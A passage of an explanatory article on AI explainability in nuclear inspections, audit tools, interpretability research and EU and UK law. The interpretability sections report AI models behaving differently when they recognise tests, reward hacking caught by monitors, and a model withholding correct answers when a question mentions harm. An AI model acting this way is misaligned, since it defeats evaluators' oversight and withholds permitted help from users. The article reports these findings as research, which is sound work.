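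The state may also ask why the IAEA looked at this site and not at a similar one across the border. The agency could not answer that with evidence from the site. It would have to describe how the model selects sites in general and show whether it produces more false alarms in some countries. Parada and colleagues note that bias in training data matters here because the IAEA has to ensure its methods are technically sound and unbiased.

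They also warn that a state could use AI to forge satellite images, to hide its own activities or to implicate another state. Even a perfect explanation of the model would then be misleading. It might correctly attribute the flag to a vapour plume above a building, although the plume existed only in the forged image. The accused state would need to know where the image came from. The IAEA does not take information from third parties at face value, but a state has reason to ask what checks the agency made.

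The agency cannot disclose everything about the model, because a full account of what it looks for, while useful to an honest state defending itself, would also help a dishonest one avoid detection. Having independent experts examine the model in confidence could reduce this conflict, but the state would then have to trust them.

### Can validation replace explanation?

The FRC's 2026 guidance and the IAEA's workshop summary could both be read as reasons to rely on tests and source checks instead of explanations. People already trust experts whose reasoning they cannot follow, such as the physicians and car mechanics mentioned by PNNL (2021), a US national laboratory. Its researchers still wanted a deeper understanding of AI because the stakes in national security were so high. Krishnan's argument from the previous debate also supports testing, since a tool meant to catch fraud can be tested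 on whether it does.

When a statement has a source, such as a contract clause, an auditor who has read the source does not need to know how a language model found it. The source is better evidence than any explanation the model could give, because she can check it independently.

Source checks are much less practical for what a tool leaves out. If one of the 689 events that the Euratom tool sets aside were relevant, an inspector who watched a random 100 of them would have about a one in seven chance of finding it. To have a 95% chance, she would have to watch 655, which is nearly all the work the tool was meant to save.

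Tests with known events are more efficient because the testers know where to look. If a tool misses a share m of relevant events, its chance of catching all n independent test events is (1 − m)ⁿ. With 60 test events and a miss rate of 5%, that chance is still about 5%, so a perfect result on 60 events is weak evidence that the tool misses fewer than one in twenty. For equally good evidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred, the testers would need about 300 events without a miss.

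Those numbers are also reliable only if the test events resemble real ones. Inspectors have few examples of states diverting nuclear material, and an audit firm's staff can plant only the kinds of fraud they have thought of. Other safeguards reduce the danger, since seals and on-site inspections may reveal what a camera tool missed, and other audit procedures may catch a fraud that journal testing missed.

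Explanations of Model N's ten flags can't show what fraud the model missed. An inspector who wants to know that should ask for test results first, and she should not accept SHAP charts in their place.

An explanation can show that this ledger differs from the ones the firm tested, which earlier tests cannot do. Suppose the retailer has moved its bookkeeping to Manila, but the accounting software still records UK time. Most ordinary entries now count as after hours. Model N will flag almost every entry with an unusual value, and each explanation will include 25 points for a late posting. An auditor who reads three or four of them will realise that the posting time is no longer a useful signal, and can correct the clock before she relies on the tool. She could not have learned this from the firm's certification file, because the tool passed its tests on companies whose bookkeepers worked during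 the day in UK time.

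## What do developers need?

In the Manila example, an auditor can correct the clock and continue her work, but the developer has to find out why the tool accepted the wrong times, because other companies' ledgers may have the same problem. The fault could be in the model, the threshold or the code that imports the ledger, and each needs a different repair. Here the import code never checks the time zone, so retraining the model would not help.

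Developers also want to predict such failures. With Model P, they can do this by hand. If every posting counts as after hours, even an ordinary entry scores 35, so the tool will flag the whole ledger. With Model N, somebody would have to think of running such a ledger through the network to see whether it fails. Mittelstadt notes that a model can be defined as interpretable if a well-informed person can consistently predict its outputs.

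Developers also need to tell whether a model has learned a sound rule or a shortcut. Suppose they train a tool to flag fraudulent journal entries, using a ledger with 50 known frauds, all posted by temporary staff whose user names begin with T. The model might learn to flag those user names. It would then do very well on more entries from that company but badly on the next client's.

Gronewald and colleagues identified why three of their detectors mostly found postings to unused accounts. These detectors learn the normal structure of a ledger and score each posting by how badly they reconstruct it. The data gave every account its own column, so a posting to an unused account filled a column the detectors had not learned to reconstruct. Where the data recorded only how often an account occurred, detectors largely missed new accounts on the other side of an entry.

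Feeding review results back into another detector barely widened the range of anomalies it found. On a public synthetic ledger with eight kinds of anomaly, hits per 100 reviews rose from 40.0 to 68.3, but the average number of kinds found rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Even a model trained on labelled examples missed one kind, cross-linked clearings, in its first 1,000 entries. The researchers suspect the cause is the data, which presents each entry separately, while these anomalies depend on links between entries. If they are right, a developer who studied only the model would miss the cause.

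### Building a model that people can read

One way to see how a model works is to build one that is readable from the start. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes several forms:

- **A points table**, or scoring system, works like Model P. Hospitals use one called APACHE III to estimate the risk of death in intensive care.
- **A rule set** flags an entry if it meets any one of several rules. The order of the rules doesn't matter.
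- **A rule list** works through "if, then" rules in order. "If the entry reverses an earlier one, don't flag it" could come before "if it was after hours, flag it".
- **An additive model** gives each feature a curve and adds up the results. The score could rise slowly with an entry's value up to £10,000 and steeply after that.

Developers usually have a computer search for the rules or points that fit the data best. The search is hard because they want few features, small whole numbers and accurate predictions all at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that models designed to be this sparse take significantly longer to train, but the extra time probably matters little for a tool that a firm retrains once a year.

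In a points table, the shortcut would appear as a line such as "user name begins with T: add 40". A developer who knew the company could question the line and delete it. She would then have to check that retraining had not brought the shortcut back in another form, for example through an account that only temporary staff use.

### When readability costs accuracy

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that interpretable models are not generally less accurate than black boxes. This is often true for tabular data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, it concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

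Accuracy may still suffer on particular data. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested several models on six data sets, and the gaps between models were largest in predicting bicycle hires. This table shows the typical size of each model's prediction errors, with extra weight on large errors, so lower is better.

| Model | Error | What a person would have to read |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 141.9 | 13 weights |
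| Additive model | 99.8 | 13 curves |
| Koike's restricted model | 66.0 | 15 simple contour maps |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 49.4 | 13 curves and about 65 contour maps |
| Better of two black boxes | 40.6 | No practical way to read it |

Koike thinks the large improvement from pairs is due to strong interactions. Time of day and day of the week are a likely example, since 8 a.m. may be busy on a Tuesday and quiet on a Sunday, and no single curve for time fits both days. On diabetes data, adding pairs to the same additive model raised its score only from 0.829 to 0.831, where 1 is perfect.

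The table also shows that a model described as readable can be hard to read in practice. According to Koike, an additive model's curves and maps can be so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. His own model allows each map only one smooth hill or valley. On the bicycle data, this restriction makes his model less accurate than the additive model with pairs, but leaves far less to inspect.

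Pairs of inputs matter for the entry-scoring tool too, because posting time and value interact in Model N. A developer who knows about this interaction can replace the network with a four-line table that gives exactly the same scores. The audit team could then easily see that a late posting alone is not enough for a flag.

A real tool with 20 features has 190 possible pairs, so the developer has to find the few that matter. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) fitted a black box called TabPFN to the data, extracted the interactions it relied on most, and added four of them to an additive model. Across a collection of regression data sets, the additive model had an average rank of 2.26 among six models. TabPFN was best at 1.63, and XGBoost, a popular black box made of many decision trees, averaged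 3.30.

These results are encouraging, but the data sets had fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features, and a rank does not show how far apart two models are. Adding a few interactions may also not be enough on other data sets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that basic additive models lose performance when interactions among many features dominate.

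Which readable model a developer chooses can matter as much as the decision to use one. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored close to XGBoost on one data set (0.701 against 0.716) but far below it on another (0.358 against 0.974). A decision tree, which is also readable, scored 0.932 on the second data set, so the low score for logistic regression did not mean that the problem needed a black box. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods and found no stable ranking among them for classification, the kind of task a flagging tool performs.

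There is less evidence from audits. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) reports that traditional rule-based journal tests produce overwhelming numbers of false positives, and that language models did better than both those tests and older machine learning methods. Simple rules can therefore be readable and still waste an audit team's time. But a poor result for traditional rules does not show how well a carefully trained points table would do. A developer can find out by training one alongside the black box and comparing which types of anomaly each misses on the firm's own data.

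### Finding a feature inside a network

Nobody has a points table that can summarise contracts or board minutes. Developers who want to understand a tool that does this have to study its trained network, an approach known as mechanistic interpretability.

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts, such as "refund" or "this request is harmful". They also call these patterns features, although they are different from input features like posting time.

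A single neuron is often a poor place to look. A famous one in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore use a second model to separate the patterns:

1. **Record.** They run many texts through the network and save its activations.
2. **Separate.** They train the second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the activations from a large collection of patterns, using only a few at a time. Each pattern is a candidate feature.
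3. **Label.** They read the texts in which one pattern is strongest and guess what those texts have in common.
4. **Change.** They strengthen or weaken the pattern while the network runs, a technique called steering, and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

The last step matters because a pattern can accompany a concept without affecting the answer. In an example from the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, a Claude Haiku model normally replied that it was an AI when asked its age. After researchers strengthened a feature connected with preschool children, it answered, "I'm 5 years old!"

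Even this kind of test needs an untrained network as a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random settings, which have learned nothing. If a method finds a "refund feature" in an untrained network as easily as in the real one, developers can't treat the finding as evidence of what the real network has learned.

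### A worked case: correct answers that disappear

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025, *Circuits Updates*) used these methods to investigate wrong answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote 129 two-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence to each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as random guessing.

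Goel and colleagues looked at the model's attention heads, the parts of the network that control how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. They found that features that detect harm interacted with a feature connected with refusal, and together these reduced the attention on the correct answer. A developer who saw only the scores might instead suspect that the model had trouble processing the longer questions.

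When the researchers then turned down that one refusal feature, accuracy returned to 93%, or about 120 of the 129 questions. This is strong evidence that the feature helped cause the errors. It also shows that developers did not need to teach the model more facts.

The problem could matter in an audit, because an auditor who asks how a bookkeeper might hide payments is also describing wrongdoing. But Goel and colleagues did not test such questions, and they presented their work as preliminary. Turning the feature down permanently could also make the model help people it should refuse.

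### How much of a network can anyone understand?

Finding one cause is far easier than explaining a whole model. The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, studies tiny networks that perform simple algorithmic tasks. Hilton (2026) reports in *AlgZoo* that the largest one its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training. They tried and failed to understand one with 432. A journal tool with 20 inputs and a single layer of 20 neurons would have 441. Hilton's standard of full understanding is demanding, but these results suggest that a complete explanation of a large language model is far off.

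The largest interpretability teams have changed their priorities. Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks' mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December). Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

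Translating a model's internal activations into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One describes a set of activations in writing, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have carried much of the information.

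Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning it. They had to check the findings with other methods because the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true or readable descriptions.

Good test results can be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested but its output doesn't show this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted an internal pattern connected with being tested, the model showed misaligned behaviour in roughly 8% of cases.

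According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools that translate activations, but these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They are becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In the companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are predictable and easy to describe concisely. If these researchers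 are right, developers could skip the second model in the steps above, but they would still have to work out how millions of describable neurons combine to produce one summary of a contract.

### What can the buyer of a closed model use?

A firm that buys access to a closed model can't do most of this, because it receives the model's text but not its activations. Its supplier often can't either. A company that sells an audit tool may be renting the language model inside it, and then only the model's developer can inspect the activations.

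The firm can still apply the logic of steering by changing the input. To test for the user-name shortcut, it could take 100 flagged entries, change only the names that begin with T, and run the entries again. If 90 lose their flags, the tool depends heavily on the name. Generative tools vary in their outputs, so the firm should run each version several times with them. Somebody has to suspect the user names before running this test, whereas a developer with a readable model could come across the shortcut without looking for it.

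The firm can also ask the developer what its internal studies found about a specific behaviour in a specific version of the model. Several companies will answer yes to "Do you use interpretability?", so it is more useful to ask whether anyone has tested if the model withholds correct answers when a question mentions fraud, and whether the test covered the version the firm is buying. If the developer runs internal monitors, the firm should ask what they look for and how often they miss it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors that detect a model cheating on its task, but such monitors might not detect an ordinary mistake about a lease.

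For daily use, the firm has to rely on what the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) calls monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. The model's written reasoning is part of that evidence, but Lindsey's warning applies to it. Mittelstadt points out that nobody can produce an explanation after the event without the right data, so the firm should save the exact input and output along with the version details it keeps for the audit file.

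A firm that designs its own process can keep the closed model's role small. In the FRC's example of selecting revenue contracts, weights that specialists can inspect produce the final score.

If the firm needs access to a model's internals, it could choose a model whose weights anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained translators for popular open models, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, released code and a demonstration of a tool that reads out concepts midway through a model's processing. The firm would need specialists to use these tools and check the results. It would also have to study the model it uses, because a feature found in an open model is no evidence that a closed one works the same way.

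## What are users, the public and people affected entitled to know?

A firm that buys a closed model can at least put its questions into the contract. Everyone else depends mostly on the law for what they can find out. Discussions of AI often call all these people "users" or "the public", although there are three audiences with different needs:

- The organisation that uses the tool, such as an audit firm or a municipality that screens job applicants. The EU AI Act calls it the deployer, and calls the company that supplies the tool the provider.
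- People in general, including investors who read audit opinions.
- A person whom a report affects, such as a rejected applicant or a bookkeeper whose entries a tool has flagged.

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier wording of Article 13 that required a system to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret its output. "Users" meant the organisations using the system, but an applicant could easily have thought the word included her. The final text says "deployers" instead.

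Recital 27, which *Transparency Obligations* quotes, defines transparency for all three audiences. People should know when they are dealing with AI, deployers should learn what the system can and cannot do, and affected persons should learn about their rights, but the definition does not include giving affected persons any information about the system. It also includes "appropriate traceability and explainability", so explainability is part of transparency. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties by itself, so the entitlements have to come from the articles.

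### What the organisation that uses a tool should receive

Articles 13 and 14 apply only to high-risk systems. These include tools for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Software that helps a doctor report on a scan could therefore count as high-risk. Testing a company's journal entries is not on the list, so an audit firm would have to ask for the same information by contract.

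According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, providers must make a system's operation transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". This requirement is about interpreting the output rather than the model, so it is closer to NIST's sense of interpretability than to the working sense. A neural network with a very good manual could probably meet it. Recital 72, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, sets a higher aim, which is that deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

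The manual, which the Act calls instructions for use, has to cover at least:

- the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy
- where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people and the input data it needs
- where applicable, any features that help to explain its output
- measures for human oversight, and changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance
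- where relevant, how to collect and read its logs

The item on explanations begins "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no explanation features may have nothing to report. The items on accuracy and input data look more useful for an audit. In the Manila example, one line in the manual requiring posting times in the bookkeepers' local time would have prevented the error, without any explanation of individual flags.

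The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people supervising it to understand its limits, spot malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or stop it. For example, a recruiter using the municipal recruitment tool that Brännström and colleagues studied might see one candidate on 81 and another on 79. She needs to know whether the two-point difference means anything, and she needs the authority to choose the second candidate anyway. Being aware of automation bias may not be enough to protect her from it. In experiments by Gastelum and colleagues, people had the most trouble with what the tool failed to mark, and a recruiter has little reason to reread the answers of a candidate ranked ninetieth.

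Teodorescu and colleagues criticize the Act for using transparency, explainability and interpretability interchangeably, which they say creates a risk of liability. They are right that the law needs clearer boundaries, since its list of definitions includes none of the three words. But Article 13 does distinguish between them. The provider must make the system's operation transparent so that the deployer can interpret the output, and features that explain the output are an extra. Providers will probably have more trouble with the requirement that the operation be "sufficiently" transparent, because the article sets no test for how much transparency is enough.

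### What people in general can find out

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets out transparency duties meant for everyone. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the main ones. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks in generated content. Deployers must tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is being used on them, and must label deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest.

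Under these duties, people learn little more than that AI is present. This article does not require a company to say why it uses emotion recognition, though data-protection law may.

For high-stakes reports, Article 50 requires less disclosure than its wording suggests. If a language model drafts an audit report that the company then publishes, the duty to label text might apply, because matters of public interest include economic and financial developments. But the firm needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance and somebody holds legal responsibility for the publication. A spelling check would not count as review. Since an audit partner has to review the report before signing it, an investor should see a label only if the partner had failed to do so. The journal tool falls outside the chatbot duty because it works in the background and doesn't interact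 directly with anyone.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a label on a carefully reviewed report might wrongly suggest that nobody had checked it. But Article 50 still doesn't require anyone to tell the investor whether a tool chose which journal entries the auditors examined.

Public registers can provide more information. In the UK, public bodies use the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common form for describing a tool, the reasons for using it, its data and the role of human reviewers. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025, though the register has grown since then. The compliance rate can't be calculated without a full list of the tools that belong on the register, but 33 records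 after nearly a year is a poor result for a mandatory scheme across central government.

Even a complete register is useful only if people read it. The survey by Smith and colleagues found that fewer than a third of end-users knew of or had used system cards, and there is little reason to expect more of them to look up government forms. A register may help mainly through journalists and campaigners, who can compare records and ask about what is missing. It can also help people affected by a tool, who have to know that it exists before they can ask how it affected them.

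### A refused phone contract

The leading European ruling on that last kind of question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient.

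When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

The Austrian data-protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision. The city refused on the ground that the agency had done enough, although it had not given her anything new. She challenged that refusal in court, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert listed four things:

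1. the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
2. the mathematical formula behind the score
3. the value it had assigned to her for each factor
4. the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as an age band

The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true. The Vienna court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts.

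### What counts as a meaningful explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers argued for years about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation, and *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) described the right's existence and scope as still contested.

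The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the right exists. It compared translations of "meaningful", which differ in whether they stress that the information should be useful, relevant, important or easy to understand, and decided that these meanings complement each other. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data concisely and in a way that is easy to understand. The person should be able to tell which of her data the company used and, as the Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) adds, how it used them. The company must provide this explanation even if its system is complicated.

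The Court derived the standard from the explanation's purpose. The GDPR gives people the right to contest such decisions, and they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for them.

A company therefore cannot meet its duty merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A formula might also include a term for "address", which CK could not use without knowing what number the agency had given her street. That is presumably why the expert asked for the values and intervals too. With all four items and some patience, CK could recalculate her score and still not know which fact about her had decided the matter.

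The Court suggested that a national court might accept a different kind of explanation, one that tells the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. To see why it can be valuable, suppose a lender scores applicants on two features, a recent change of address and a missed payment, and refuses anyone who scores above 32. The lender could use either of two models, with the same numbers as Models N and P in the earlier example.

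| Applicant | Score from N | N's result | Score from P | P's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent move only | 20 | Accept | 35 | Refuse |
| Missed payment only | 30 | Accept | 45 | Refuse |
| Both | 70 | Refuse | 70 | Refuse |

As before, SHAP would give an applicant with both features the same account under either model, but the counterfactual explanations would differ. Under N, the lender would have accepted her if either feature had been absent, but under P only if both had been.

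That difference matters if the missed payment is a mistake in the records. Under N, correcting it would be enough to get her the loan. Under P, she would still score 35, so she would also have to challenge the weight the lender gives to a recent move.

Counterfactuals have weaknesses too. A decision often has several, and the company chooses which to mention. Under N, the lender could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan if she had not moved, and leave out the mistaken payment. The GDPR gives her some protection through a separate right of access, which lets her obtain her personal data and check them. A counterfactual also does not explain why a recent move should count against anyone. One of SCHUFA's complainants wanted to know something similar about his flat.

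### Who checks that the explanation is true?

The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation can be clear but wrong. "Equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not explain the refusal. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the result CK received, the agency must explain the difference.

CK can't easily verify the new explanation either. An explanation short enough to understand is likely to leave out details needed to check it, and a complete check might require the formula and other people's scores. To address this, the Court ruled that if a company thinks the information includes trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

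A company can therefore no longer refuse access merely by claiming a trade secret. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion and requires a case-by-case decision. Dividing the work this way is sensible because the authority can test the formula while the person gets an answer she can use. But it depends on authorities having the time and specialists to do the testing.

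It is also slow. The Court ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply the ruling to her dispute. Few people would pursue a case for that long over €10 a month, so most will get only what a company chooses to send after their first request.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right that CK relied on concerns decisions that software makes alone. A company might try to avoid this right by having a separate business, or an employee, make the final decision. The Court had limited the first tactic in 2023, in a case about the German agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

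In other cases, a person really does decide. Suppose an internal audit tool flags a bookkeeper's entries, an auditor investigates, and the company dismisses the bookkeeper. If the auditor examined the evidence properly, the dismissal was not fully automated, and the bookkeeper would probably not be entitled to the explanation that CK won.

Article 86 of the AI Act is meant for decisions that involve both an AI system and a person. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation if a deployer used the output of an Annex III system to make a decision that significantly affects them, and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", even if a person made the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so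 it fills gaps in the GDPR without replacing it.

The bookkeeper could use Article 86 only if the tool counted as an Annex III system. It might count if the company used it to monitor and evaluate its staff, but probably not if an outside firm used it only to test the accounts.

The rejected candidate in the municipality's recruitment example has a clearer case, but she cannot tell whether to rely on the GDPR or on Article 86 because the output does not show whether software or a person scored her answers. Her simplest option is to ask under both.

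The European consumer organisation BEUC wants EU guidelines that tie explanations to enforcement and redress. Its paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) also argues that the GDPR's definition of the right to explanation applies to the AI Act. If courts agree, a deployer could not satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act by giving someone a formula, which is also not enough under the GDPR.

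### Which rights apply now?

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. The stated reasons were that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. This is the position in December 2026:

| Rule | Who benefits | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person affected | Yes |
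| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | From 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The deployer's overseers | On the same dates as Article 13 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | People in general | Since 2 August 2026, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for marking content from older systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Formally since 2 August 2026, but probably with little effect until 2 December 2027 |

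The postponement does not mention Article 86, so the article follows the general starting date, which appears in EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the right it grants covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer can argue that no system counts as high-risk, and the regulation doesn't expressly settle the question.

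If a company put a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only after a significant change in its design. Public authorities must make such systems comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. A municipality that began using a recruitment tool in 2026 would therefore have to comply by 2030, but a private employer with an equally old tool built only for companies might never have to, as long as nobody redesigned it. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this "a structural gap in the law" and reports critics' fears that the delay will weaken the Act at a critical moment.

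The GDPR has no such exemption for old software. For now, it is much stronger than the other law for someone who wants to know why a tool counted against her.

### Six kinds of explanation in the UK guidance

Neither law says in detail what a good explanation contains. The most detailed British attempt comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute. Their guidance divides explanations into six types. For the rejected job candidate, they would cover:

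- **Rationale:** why the tool gave her that score, in plain language.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the tool, and whom she can ask for a human review.
- **Data:** which information about her counted, and what data went into training the tool.
- **Fairness:** what the municipality did to prevent bias, and whether it treated her like similar candidates.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the tool is, and how the municipality checks this.
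- **Impact:** how the use of the tool may affect her and other people.

Only the first type gives reasons for the candidate's score, which is explainability in the working sense. A chart of SHAP values would cover part of that type and none of the other five. Those five are largely information about the system and the people behind it, so they belong mostly to transparency. No type corresponds to interpretability. A readable model would make the rationale easier to give, but the candidate does not have to read the model herself.

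*Explaining decisions made with AI*, a 2019 consultation draft by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, said that if people would expect an explanation from a human decision-maker, they should expect one from whoever is accountable for the AI system, even when a human made the final decision. The draft also argued that the GDPR implicitly gives people a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice largely adopted this view for Article 15 more than five years later.

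The final edition, published in May 2020, sets out good practice. It is not a statutory code, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. Its legal chapter is dated because Parliament rewrote the UK rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the ICO then put the guidance under review. The ruling in CK's case does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. The six types remain a useful checklist because they do not depend on the wording of any one article.

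### Reasons to hold something back

The objection companies raise most readily is that explanations would reveal trade secrets, and it is sometimes a good one. If a points table has twelve yes-or-no criteria, a competitor could reconstruct it from 13 well-chosen scores. They would need one score with no criteria met and one for each criterion met alone. Detailed explanations to thousands of customers could reveal much the same information. Yet SCHUFA now lets consumers add up their own points, so at least one large agency decided it could do business without keeping its table secret.

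Security is a stronger objection for tools that look for wrongdoing. A counterfactual explanation of Model N would show an innocent bookkeeper that her entry would not have been flagged if she had posted it during the day, but it would also show a dishonest one that the tool ignores late postings as long as the amounts look ordinary. The company could explain the innocent bookkeeper's entry to her and reserve the threshold and the general rule for inspectors, who have their own routes to that information. UK law made a similar compromise for the intelligence services. According to the ICO and Turing draft, people could ask for the reasoning behind the processing of their data, subject to a national security exemption.

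Privacy limits how far one person can compare her treatment with other people's. The list of scores that the Austrian expert wanted would have helped CK see whether the agency applied its rule consistently. Removing the names might not have protected the other people on it, because a date of birth and an address are usually enough to identify a neighbour. An authority can make the comparison without showing CK their data, and it can compare far more cases than she could.

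Too much information can also defeat its purpose. For *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI*, Krook, Winter and colleagues (2024) held workshops with people from industry, government and universities. One participant warned that a complicated explanation could be counterproductive, because the customer would ask again why the company had refused her loan. Another thought that "assisted by AI" would be far too little information for a doctor whose software suggests that a patient has cancer. The workshops gathered opinions and did not measure what people understood. But those opinions fit the Court's insistence on concise explanations and support giving the doctor and the borrower different amounts of detail.

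A more basic criticism is that explanations may distract from the quality of decisions. According to Gyevnar and colleagues, the legal scholars Edwards and Veale warned of an "illusion of a legal right", where a law could permit poor automated decisions as long as everyone affected receives some sort of explanation. Edwards and Veale preferred a "right to better decisions", with measures such as assessing a system's impact on people's data rights.

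Krook and colleagues give the example of a government that uses software to sort job seekers into categories that determine how much support they get. The simple solution is a disclaimer that the system can be inaccurate or biased. The better one includes training on how to use the system, timely support, and a procedure for complaints and appeals. A job seeker in the wrong category would need the appeal to get the mistake corrected, because she would learn from the disclaimer only that mistakes happen.

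## Can an explanation look right and still be wrong?

A job seeker who appeals against her category will dispute the reason she was given. If that reason played no part in the decision, disproving it won't help her, because the software would put her in the same category again.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility, which is how well it convinces people.

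Suppose the supplier of the entry-scoring tool adds an explanation to every flag, and one reads "flagged because the amount is a round sum". Auditors know that people who invent amounts often choose round ones, so the explanation is plausible, but it is false because the tool uses only the posting time and whether the value is unusual.

An explanation can also sound wrong but be correct. For the fraud tool that had learned to flag user names beginning with T, a correct explanation could be "flagged because the user name begins with T". An auditor who dismissed explanations that sounded silly would reject the one that exposed the fault.

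Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation seems good, because anyone who understood the model well enough to answer would not need the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation for a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

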